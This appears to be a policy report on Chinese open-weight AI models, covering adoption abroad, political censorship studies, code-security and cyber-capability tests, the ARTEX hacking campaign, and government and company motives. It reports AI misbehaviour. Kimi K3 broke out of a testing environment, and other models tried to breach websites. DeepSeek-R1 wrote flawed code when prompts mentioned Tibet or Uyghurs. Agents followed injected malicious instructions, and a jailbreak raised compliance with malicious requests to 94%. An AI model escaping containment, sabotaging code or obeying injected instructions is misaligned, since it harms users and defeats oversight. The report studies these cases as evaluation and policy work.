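Chinese developers may not keep publishing their best work. The Wire China reports that Alibaba's latest Qwen models are available only by subscription, and that the licence for MiniMax's newest open model gives the company a share of especially profitable uses. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek were still publishing their main models. Alibaba also still publishes some models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running Qwen3.8-27B on his laptop in November, and the Thai team at iApp built on the same model.

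If Alibaba publishes only its smaller models, the effect will depend on which Alibaba models each team uses. Sunbird could keep Qwen 3 or use its Ugandan text to train a Gemma model. AI Singapore would still have a base model of about the right size, but it might lose the large model it used to train version 4.5. Its method copies the probability that the larger model gives to each possible next word, and paid services usually reveal only a few of those probabilities. Firms like Entermind, which want the largest model they can get, would have to pay the supplier's price or accept a smaller model.

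### Who publicised these cases

Most of these accounts come from parties with an interest in the outcome. Alibaba announced the Singapore model, and a day later *Alibaba powers AI Singapore's latest large language model* (Fan, 2025), an article in China's state-run China Daily, called it "a significant expansion of China's open-source AI models on the global stage". Google published its own account of the same programme, which did not focus on Qwen. Malaysian politicians launched the two DeepSeek projects, and the first launch was in doubt within a day. None of these announcements shows how many people went on to use the products.

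Rakuten illustrates the opposite bias. A company that expects criticism for using a Chinese model has little reason to mention it, and outsiders could identify the one Rakuten used only because the files were public. They can't check the files of products that run on private servers. Publicity may therefore overstate adoption in countries where a Chinese partner is welcome and understate it where one is unwelcome.

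The cases show that capable teams chose Chinese weights when other models were available, and that at least one of these teams works with several suppliers, but they cannot show how common either choice is. In none of them did a Chinese supplier raise a price, withdraw a service or demand a political favour from a user who could not leave. But the oldest project dates only from May 2025, and a supplier would have little reason to try any of this while still competing for customers.

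## Tests of the models: political slant, security and attack capability

A hospital that runs its own copy of a Chinese model is safe from price rises and cut-offs, but it keeps whatever the developer trained into the weights. Since 2023, academics, security companies and two government institutes have tested such models by questioning them about Chinese politics, checking the code they write and having them attack simulated computer networks.

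### Answers to political questions

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, PNAS Nexus, 2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones. Pan and Xu based their 145 questions on Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that Beijing had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations.

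When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8% of the time. CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, summarises the Chinese range as 30 to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM. The models differed less in how often they got the facts wrong. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts completely, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10% for the American models. The automatic accuracy check agreed with human judges 83% of the time, so small differences mean little. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

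Pan and Xu think government rules are an important part of why Chinese models refuse more often on sensitive topics. Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many developers must pass a security assessment before launch. If Chinese training text were the main cause, asking in English should have removed most of the gap, but refusal rates depended much less on the language than on the developer's country. If Chinese models were just weaker, the gap should have been as large on 30 less sensitive topics, but it was much smaller. ChatGLM, which refused least, was a version from before the rules took effect, though it also came from a university, which could equally explain its openness. Pan and Xu caution that their snapshot cannot prove what caused the refusals.

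The study has two larger gaps for people who download weights. First, Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, three of the four Chinese models they tested date from that year, and none of the four is Qwen, the base of most new derivatives. Second, they reached the models through APIs, so some of the refusals may have come from a filter on the supplier's servers, which a downloaded copy would not include.

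CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. Its political test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site. CAISI measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points each model's answers agreed with. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's models agreed with 5% of them in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. According to CAISI's own summary, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives as the American ones.

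CAISI has a political task as well as a technical one. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to look for foreign influence in "adversary" AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign models is "dangerous and shortsighted". The test also looks for only one government's talking points, so the American models' low scores are not evidence that they are neutral about the United States. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, describes Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as having its own slant, as DeepSeek does.

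CAISI's later test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is more useful for judging influence in the Global South, because it included Spanish and Arabic. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's because CAISI had enlarged its question set. A Colombian or Egyptian using the model in their own language would see little of the slant that a Chinese speaker in Kuala Lumpur would see. It is unclear whether the same is true in Thai, Swahili or Indonesian, or of Qwen in any of these languages.

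*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) used software that tells censored Chinese text from uncensored text with 91% accuracy, and found signs of censorship in every model it evaluated. The main concern is that controls meant for people inside China may spread to Chinese speakers abroad. Censored text can also reach American models through their training data. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in Nature that, as part of a case study of China's media, identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset. The research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

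### Whether a downloaded copy or a derivative keeps the slant

Running a model locally does not remove its political slant. The clearest evidence is in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The American security company ran the downloaded weights of DeepSeek-R1 without any outside filter and asked for ordinary software. When the request said the code was for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, R1 refused 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. R1 often planned the code in detail in its reasoning and then refused to write it. Because no outside filter was running, the refusals must have come from the weights.

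CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. This model had the same biases, often in a stronger form. A developer can therefore introduce a slant by training a model on a Chinese model's output, even if the base model is American. AI Singapore used a large Qwen model as the teacher for its latest SEA-LION, so SEA-LION is an obvious candidate for the same test.

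Ordinary fine-tuning probably leaves most of the slant in place too. For example, the Thai team at iApp trained its version of Qwen on handwriting and Thai law, and there is no reason why that should change the model's answers about Tibet. This is only an expectation, because none of these studies fine-tuned a Chinese model and then repeated the political questions. Pan and Xu cite concern about GeoGPT, a geology chatbot built on Qwen, but did not test it.

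A team could probably remove the political refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, calls refusals of harmful requests easy to reverse, and political refusals are likely to be just as easy. Correcting false or missing information takes more work, since the team has to supply the facts and decide which version is right. A government paying for a national model might also prefer its own slant. Pan and Xu have published all 145 questions, so any team could test both its base model and its derivative on them and compare the answers.

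These tests score a model's answers, but none measures whether a reader's opinion changed. Pan and Xu expect the largest effect on people who know little about a subject and cannot tell that an answer leaves something out. Censorship can also spill into harmless subjects, as when DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall. Chinese politics would rarely come up in a tool that reads handwriting or translates farming advice, but much more often in a school chatbot that answers history questions.

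### The security of the code

CrowdStrike mainly tested whether political words make R1 write worse code. The researchers paired each of 50 programming tasks with 121 combinations of phrases about who the code was for, none of which should have affected the result. They sent every version five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Without the extra phrases, 19% of R1's answers contained serious security flaws. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%.

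CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%. Each combination produced 250 answers, so the Tibet version had 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. The Tibet phrase was one of 121 combinations, and a few of that many will look unusual by chance. The pattern across combinations is harder to dismiss, because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code. Another AI model judged the flaws, and it was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had checked. CrowdStrike sells protection against such flaws, but it published its method in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

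In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site looked finished, but it had no working check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws. A website for a football fan club also had some flaws, but they were much milder.

None of this shows a deliberate backdoor, a weakness that the developer planted to exploit later. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate certain words with something bad, and that this association may have affected unrelated work, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The pattern fits this explanation better than sabotage, since a saboteur would gain little from a fault that appears in eight more answers out of every hundred. But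 testing cannot rule out a backdoor, because a tester would have to find the phrase that activates it, and nobody can do that simply by inspecting the weights.

Ordinary security weaknesses may matter more to a bank or ministry. CAISI tested agents (AI programs that carry out tasks using other software) by exposing them to malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and passed on users' login details. The same DeepSeek model also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common technique to get past its refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. Newer DeepSeek models have since replaced those tested and may be more secure. A company that builds an agent on any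 open model will have to test its security itself.

### How far behind the closed models are

In July 2026, AISI measured the gap in attack capability between open and closed models by matching each open model with the closed models that scored about the same and counting the months between their releases. It ran 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from the level of a technical non-expert to that of a specialist with more than ten years' experience. It also used "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must work through on its own. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

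On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the range, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. CAISI found a longer gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, but its comparison covered five fields, only one of which was hacking.

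| Open model | Test | Closed model it compares with | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber range | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, cyber range | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields combined | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
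| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |

Estimates of the gap for a single model run from two months to eight, depending on who chose the tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and developers could not have trained on some of them because they were not public. That makes its figure more trustworthy than DeepSeek's, although CAISI also has a stake in showing an American lead. AISI's result for DeepSeek on the cyber range falls outside its headline estimate of four to seven months because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the strongest closed models for hacking even when it came out.

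CAISI combines its tests with a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance that the model solves the task at

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then converts the capabilities into a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. These success rates show the gap better than the number of months does, because closed models improve faster in some months than in others.

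The assessment of Kimi K3 shows how quickly the gap between open-weight and closed models can change. AISI and CAISI tested the model together shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the attack test The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. On a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never gained full control over what the program runs, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

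UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. They ran only a selection of their tests, and they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, so ordinary customers would be able to do less with them. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence.

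K3 also broke out of an AISI testing environment, as Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026. Unlike models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests that summer, it did not try to break into other organisations' websites.

### Biology

There is much less evidence about biological weapons. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best models overall first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and now beat them by up to 60%. It gives no separate figure for open-weight models on these questions. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss on biology before release and found it not much stronger than other open models.

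CAISI's general science scores suggest that the gap may be smaller in biology than in hacking. On FrontierScience, a set of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On CAISI's hacking benchmark, they scored 32% and 71%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests differ in difficulty and answering science questions is not the same as helping someone do dangerous laboratory work. Still, a lag measured on cyber tasks is not a measure of the lag in biology, and AISI warns against using its figure that way. Ding and Anderson report that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told an audience in Hong Kong that models would soon be capable enough in biology to do real harm.

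### Attacks that used DeepSeek

The best-documented case of misuse became public in October 2026. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that a China-linked hacking group used DeepSeek and another commercial model through a tool called ARTEX. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that the campaign reached more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telecommunications companies, and American defence and semiconductor organisations.

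Reports differ on how many of these attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers did further damage inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) cites an estimate of about 140 compromised targets, which CrowdStrike gave to the news site CyberScoop and which includes cases where it had only moderate confidence.

CrowdStrike has tracked the group's intrusions since 2021, so it could already hack without AI. AI increased the speed and breadth of its attacks. A CrowdStrike executive told CyberScoop that a person typing commands might manage up to 40 an hour, while the group's system could exceed 1,500. A human operator still gave the instructions, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Other hackers have used the same tool, including some extortion gangs and one hacker who attacked South Korean financial institutions.

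The campaign shows that a Chinese open-weight model was good enough for real attacks, but not that open weights made the attacks possible. ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It is unclear whether the hackers paid for DeepSeek's API or ran their own copy of the model, and only running their own copy would have depended on published weights.

### What a gap of four to seven months means

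AISI presents the gap of four to seven months (about 17 to 30 weeks) between closed and open models as time to prepare. When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, defenders with access to it can find and fix weaknesses before an open model catches up. In the simulation by Landolt and colleagues, the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks, so the real gap is about the right size. But it helps only defenders who can use the closed model, and American government departments and large software companies are more likely to have access than a hospital in Kampala.

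The gap is also an average over past releases, and the next gap could be longer or shorter. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had measured. If open models had kept to the same delay, one would have matched them between August and November. Kimi K3, released three months after the two models, fell well short of them. AISI says its July result does not predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps.

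Cheap open models can be more dangerous than their average scores suggest. At the prices AISI used, a full attempt at the cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At DeepSeek's price, an attacker can afford to fail often. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, as Kimi K3's single success suggests, ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real networks have defenders who would notice repeated failures, which reduces this advantage. Hardware is another obstacle. Webster notes that running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment, so many attackers would have to rent it from a company that could shut them out.

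AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not try to tune them for the tasks. People who download the weights can tune them after release, so a model's abilities on release day are closer to a minimum than a maximum. Later measurements will be harder to interpret, because Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot began reducing the attack abilities of their new models in the autumn of 2026. A wider gap after that would not necessarily mean that Chinese laboratories had fallen further behind.

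## What governments and companies say open release is for

Chinese officials wrote support for open source into AI policy years before any Chinese laboratory had a language model that foreigners wanted to use. They have given different reasons for it at home and abroad, and the companies that publish the weights have their own reasons.

### Chinese policy at home and abroad

The State Council, China's cabinet, endorsed "open source" and "open" collaboration in its 2017 plan for AI. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the purpose was to combine the strengths of Chinese universities, companies and government bodies for national development, a goal that could be met without foreign users.

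Xi Jinping's remark the following year that AI had a "lead goose" effect was also about the domestic economy. He was telling the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that progress in AI would pull other Chinese industries along, so the phrase is poor evidence of a plan to win influence through open models.

Chinese officials began addressing foreigners more directly in October 2023, when the Foreign Ministry announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. That initiative and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 both promote open-source AI across borders, in the name of "equal rights to develop and use AI". Chinese officials have told African governments much the same. Meinhardt and colleagues note the implied contrast with American export controls and closed models.

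The State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, encouraged universities to count open-source work alongside publications when they assess performance. It also called for open-source projects with international influence. That call is the closest any of these policies comes to stating an influence motive, though Chinese officials use "international influence" for almost anything well known abroad.

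In a November 2025 speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea, *习近平在亚太经合组织第三十二次领导人非正式会议第二阶段会议上的讲话*, Xi (2025) called for deeper open-source cooperation and a competitive environment for innovation. He also promoted a new World AI Cooperation Organization, which would supply AI "public goods" through joint work on development strategies, rules and technical standards.

In September 2026, Xi told foreign leaders that China's new five-year plan, which began that year, was a "cooperation list" for the rest of the world, according to The Tribune's *BRICS must rally Global South*. The phrase promotes trade and investment in general and doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model.

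### The World AI Cooperation Organization and the BRICS proposal

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization for China on 16 July 2026. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs announcement, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and global governance, but does not mention open source. The RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the organization's objectives in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

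The 29 founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more governments signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania.

Homeland Security Newswire describes the organization as a means of spreading Chinese open models abroad, and warns that an institution able to spread a resource "can also meter it". So far that is only a possibility, since an American and a Kazakh official can download the same Qwen file under the same licence without the organization's help. The organization could matter more for things that can't be downloaded, such as training, processors and technical support.

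Xi tied open source to the Global South most explicitly at the September 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies. In a speech on the first day (Xi, 2026, *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session I*), he urged members to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and invited them to join the new organization. He had made a similar appeal in Shanghai that July, in a speech printed by People's Daily (2026).

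The next day he was more specific. Xinhua's *Highlights of Xi's remarks on BRICS cooperation* (2026) quotes him as promising that China would "be a pioneer in establishing a BRICS AI open source community". In the same speech he offered training courses, support for work on language models, a BRICS cloud platform, help with smart factories and developing standards, and an alliance to train engineers. A member that accepted all of this would depend on China far more than one that only downloaded a model.

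The other members' response is unclear. The Business Times' *Xi pitches China-led open-source AI ecosystem at Brics summit amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the joint declaration called for cooperation on access to AI but did not explicitly address Xi's pitch. But the leaders issued the declaration on Saturday, the day before Xi proposed the community, so the omission is weak evidence of how they received the idea. China will host the next summit, in 2027.

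The security establishment has also presented openness as an answer to American pressure. In a journal article published that weekend, State Security Minister Chen Yixin accused certain countries of using blacklists and closed-source ecosystems to "sever global AI industrial chains and supply chains".

Chinese academics can be blunter than ministers. In *全球南方视角下的大金砖人工智能合作*, a Fudan University report, Jiang (2026) attributes AI cooperation among BRICS countries to the need for industrial development, for a stronger voice and greater global influence, and for escape from rich countries' control over technology and rules. The report covers cooperation among all the members, so it isn't direct evidence of why Beijing lets Alibaba publish weights.

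### What Americans say

The US government has stated the influence motive more plainly. President Trump called DeepSeek's R1 "a wake-up call", and the White House wrote in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. The White House wanted leading American open models founded on American values, but it left the decision to publish with developers and limited the government's role to creating favourable conditions.

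On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications to foreign buyers. One of the order's stated aims is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI developed by America's adversaries. Like Xi's BRICS offer, these packages could tie buyers to much more than a model.

OpenAI published gpt-oss the month after the Action Plan and said that American open models would help expand "democratic AI rails". But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said soon after the release of DeepSeek's R1 that the company had been on the wrong side of history over open source, and he announced plans for an open model in March, four months before the plan. The government's policy therefore can't have prompted the original decision, although fear of losing developers to DeepSeek might have.

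Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a more commercial account in a 2024 essay defending Llama. He wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would cost a company that did. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, as Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones. He argued that openness would help the United States and its allies against China, though a company that feared restrictions on open models would have reason to tell Washington the same thing.

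Nvidia presents its Nemotron models as an open platform for developers. It also has a business reason to publish them, since people need processors to run free models and Nvidia sells most of the suitable ones.

Meinhardt and colleagues judge that DeepSeek's success, and the Chinese releases that followed, probably made Americans more willing to accept the risks of open weights to compete with China. They add that some of this change had begun earlier. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that American policy may also trade some safety for influence.

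### Why a company would give its model away

Kotasthane and colleagues propose five reasons why Chinese companies publish weights, and think that several operate at once.

| Reason | Who benefits | Does it explain publishing instead of selling? |
|---|---|---|
| Training is cheap | The developer | No, it only makes a free release affordable |
| Prestige | The developer and the state | Yes |
| Free models undercut American prices | All competitors of the American laboratories | Partly |
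| State-backed finance can absorb the cost | The developer | No, it only makes a free release affordable |
| Free models increase demand for cloud services, hardware and energy | Companies that sell those things | Yes, for a company like Alibaba |

The claim that training is cheap also needs qualifying. Kotasthane and colleagues cite DeepSeek's disclosure that R1 cost $294,000 to train, but that figure covers only the reasoning stage, which started from V3, a model that had already cost millions. The same paper puts the cost of training a leading open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million.

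State-backed finance lowers AI developers' costs. Some Chinese provinces give companies vouchers for 20 to 50% of the cost of the cloud computing they use for training. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that China's capital controls also keep household savings in state banks, which gives the government cheap money to direct at favoured industries. This has led to too many companies chasing the same customers, as happened with solar panels. By early 2026, developers had registered 820 language models with China's internet regulator. In such a severe price war, releasing a model openly may be the only way to get it noticed. Subsidies therefore helped create a reason for open release, even if no official wanted influence abroad.

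Alibaba explains open release as a way to increase later sales. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open source "will drive demand for AI" and for the computing needed to train and run it. In early 2026 he said that companies that only make models struggle to earn money from open source, unlike companies such as Alibaba and Google, which sell everything from cloud computing to applications. DeepSeek is in the first group, but some of its business doesn't depend on foreign users, because it has installed models on the premises of public-sector clients in China. At least 72 local governments were using versions of its models by March 2025, according to a report cited by Meinhardt and colleagues.

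American export controls may leave Chinese laboratories with too few processors to serve users worldwide, in which case publishing a model's weights lets other companies serve it. Suppose a laboratory could earn $50 million a year by selling access to a closed model, but only $20 million if it published the weights, because other companies would host the model too. A company with a cloud business might recover the lost $30 million from new customers, while a laboratory without one would keep the model closed. But if that laboratory had only enough processors to serve $25 million worth of requests, publishing would cost it just $5 million a year, and a better reputation might be worth that much.

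Kotasthane and colleagues reject scarce chips as the main explanation for open release. They accept that serving a popular model takes far more processors than training one, but cite reports of idle capacity in Chinese clouds. They add that Alibaba, which has the most processors in China, publishes the most models, while smaller companies often tried to sell access first. Meta published Llama without facing export controls, so a company can want to publish without being short of chips. But Alibaba and Meta have other businesses that benefit from free models, so their choices don't show that a shortage makes no difference to DeepSeek or Moonshot. The paper also reports pressure on Chinese cloud companies to raise their prices, which is somewhat at odds with idle capacity.

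A foreign bank may refuse to send its records to a company in Hangzhou at any price. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that the Chinese government could gain access to data that users send to Chinese services. Running a local copy of the model largely avoids this risk, so Chinese developers have more to gain from publishing weights than an American company whose service foreigners already trust. The advantage disappears once a customer moves to the developer's own cloud, so a company that relies on open weights to overcome distrust may struggle to sell anything afterwards.

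Open release helps companies recruit, because researchers like others to see and use their work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing earned the company respect. That respect helps a start-up hire people whom Alibaba or ByteDance could pay more. Liang also wanted Chinese companies to stop leaving technical innovation to others, so national pride was probably part of his motive, although he describes it as his own and not as something he was told to do.

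Open release can undercut American companies, because free models make it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to charge high prices. But all their competitors share the benefit, so a single start-up has little reason to fund it, while a government or a company as large as Alibaba has more. In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, the company's Yang Zhilin said that publishing a leading model would probably be irrational. He said "it's the laggards who might do that", since a trailing model has no value otherwise. Moonshot later published Kimi K2, and Yang then described the decision as a mixture of belief and market tactics.

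### Whether Beijing chose openness

The timing suggests that companies chose open release before the government saw a use for it. Chinese laboratories were building on Meta's Llama in 2023, and Alibaba and DeepSeek were publishing weights well before R1 made them famous. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. In their account, officials then saw from foreign praise that open models could be a tool of influence, and became slower to restrict the weights. This inference is reasonable, but they cite no internal document recording the change of mind.

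Official support since then fits their account. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted attention. Later in 2025, an article in a special issue of the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* on lessons from DeepSeek credited the company with raising China's "international influence" and called for a national open-source ecosystem. There would have been less reason to call for one if the government had already been running such a strategy. Meinhardt and colleagues report that the state has mostly helped by creating good conditions, such as training engineers and building computing centres, and that some local governments now fund open-source work directly.

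However, Beijing had already promoted open-source AI to foreign governments in its 2023 initiative, before DeepSeek became prominent. Companies then supplied models good enough to make that promise attractive.

A company can also take account of what officials want without being ordered to. The Chinese government's campaign against large technology companies, which began in late 2020, showed executives the risks of displeasing it. Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5 five months after officials embraced DeepSeek. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the release to competition from other open models, which is enough to explain it, but a wish to please Beijing would have had the same result.

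### Separating influence from profit

Xi's speeches are good evidence that China wants credit for open models and that its diplomats think other governments will value them. The speeches can't establish why Alibaba published Qwen, because a government can claim credit for a decision it had no part in. An instruction to officials at home is stronger evidence than a promise to a foreign audience, since ministries have to act on it. Yang's remark about laggards is also useful because he had no obvious reason to make open release look good, though even a sincere executive may mention only the reasons that sound good to investors or regulators.

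A ministry ordering or paying a company to publish a strong model at a loss would be better evidence of a government motive than public statements are. Alibaba has begun selling its latest Qwen models by subscription, and there is no public sign that officials tried to stop it. That points towards a commercial motive for the earlier releases, although officials could have objected in private or decided that Alibaba's smaller open models were enough.

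Where a company spends its effort can also be evidence of its motives. Alibaba's help for Singapore's national model could pay off in cloud sales. Years of similar help for a Lao or Togolese model, with little prospect of sales, would be harder to explain unless the company wanted prestige or Beijing had asked for it. The training places that Xi promised to developing countries show that Beijing will pay for goodwill, but it can do that without influencing a company's decision to publish weights.

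If Yang is right that laboratories publish their models because they are behind, a Chinese laboratory should stop publishing when it takes the lead. Yang's reasoning could not explain why a laboratory would keep publishing models better than any closed rival's, since it would be giving up large sales.

The United States has already funded open models that would not pay for themselves. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation, a government agency, and Nvidia committed about $150 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, to build fully open models for scientists. The institute does not need to sell anything in return. Officials said the money would support both research and American leadership. Since researchers need open models anyway, it is impossible to tell from the grant how much American leadership mattered in the decision.

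The clearest sign that China uses open release for influence would be access that depended on politics. Kotasthane and colleagues think Beijing may eventually offer members of the World AI Cooperation Organization help with fine-tuning, evaluation and computing that other countries would not get. If Alibaba turned away a willing buyer in a non-member country while serving a less profitable one in a member country, the most likely reason would be the state's interest in influence, because Alibaba would lose paying customers under such a rule.

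## What was released, restricted and withheld in 2026

In 2026, Chinese companies released their most capable open-weight models so far, and the Chinese government drafted export controls that would cover the next ones. These decisions are better evidence than speeches of how China weighs foreign adoption against danger, because each had a drawback.

### MOFCOM's talks with the laboratories

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 had impressed Silicon Valley by matching models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at autonomous tasks. Beijing had let Z.ai publish the model, while the Trump administration, having ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, was still debating how the company should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AISI's tests put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so the two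 governments were not judging equal models.

Chinese officials were also uneasy about foreign access to the country's most advanced models. In early July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing it. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The Jamestown Foundation adds that officials raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

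ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed, so the officials cannot have been worried only about open weights. Their interest in theft also suggests they wanted to keep valuable secrets in China. A ban on public release would have served both that purpose and safety.

Chinese legal scholars had already proposed ways to sort models by risk. At a May roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would only file paperwork for basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. By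 late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining tiered control to the public.

An engineer at Z.ai told Jamestown that publishing the largest models changes little because few people have the computers to run them at a dangerous scale, and the only country that has them, the United States, has stronger models of its own. But cloud companies can host a published model and rent it out cheaply, so users don't need their own computers to run it.

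### Xi's speech of 17 July

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a day it had displaced Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking of models for building web pages, the first Chinese model to do so, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The next day, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed a company to publish such a capable model. Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

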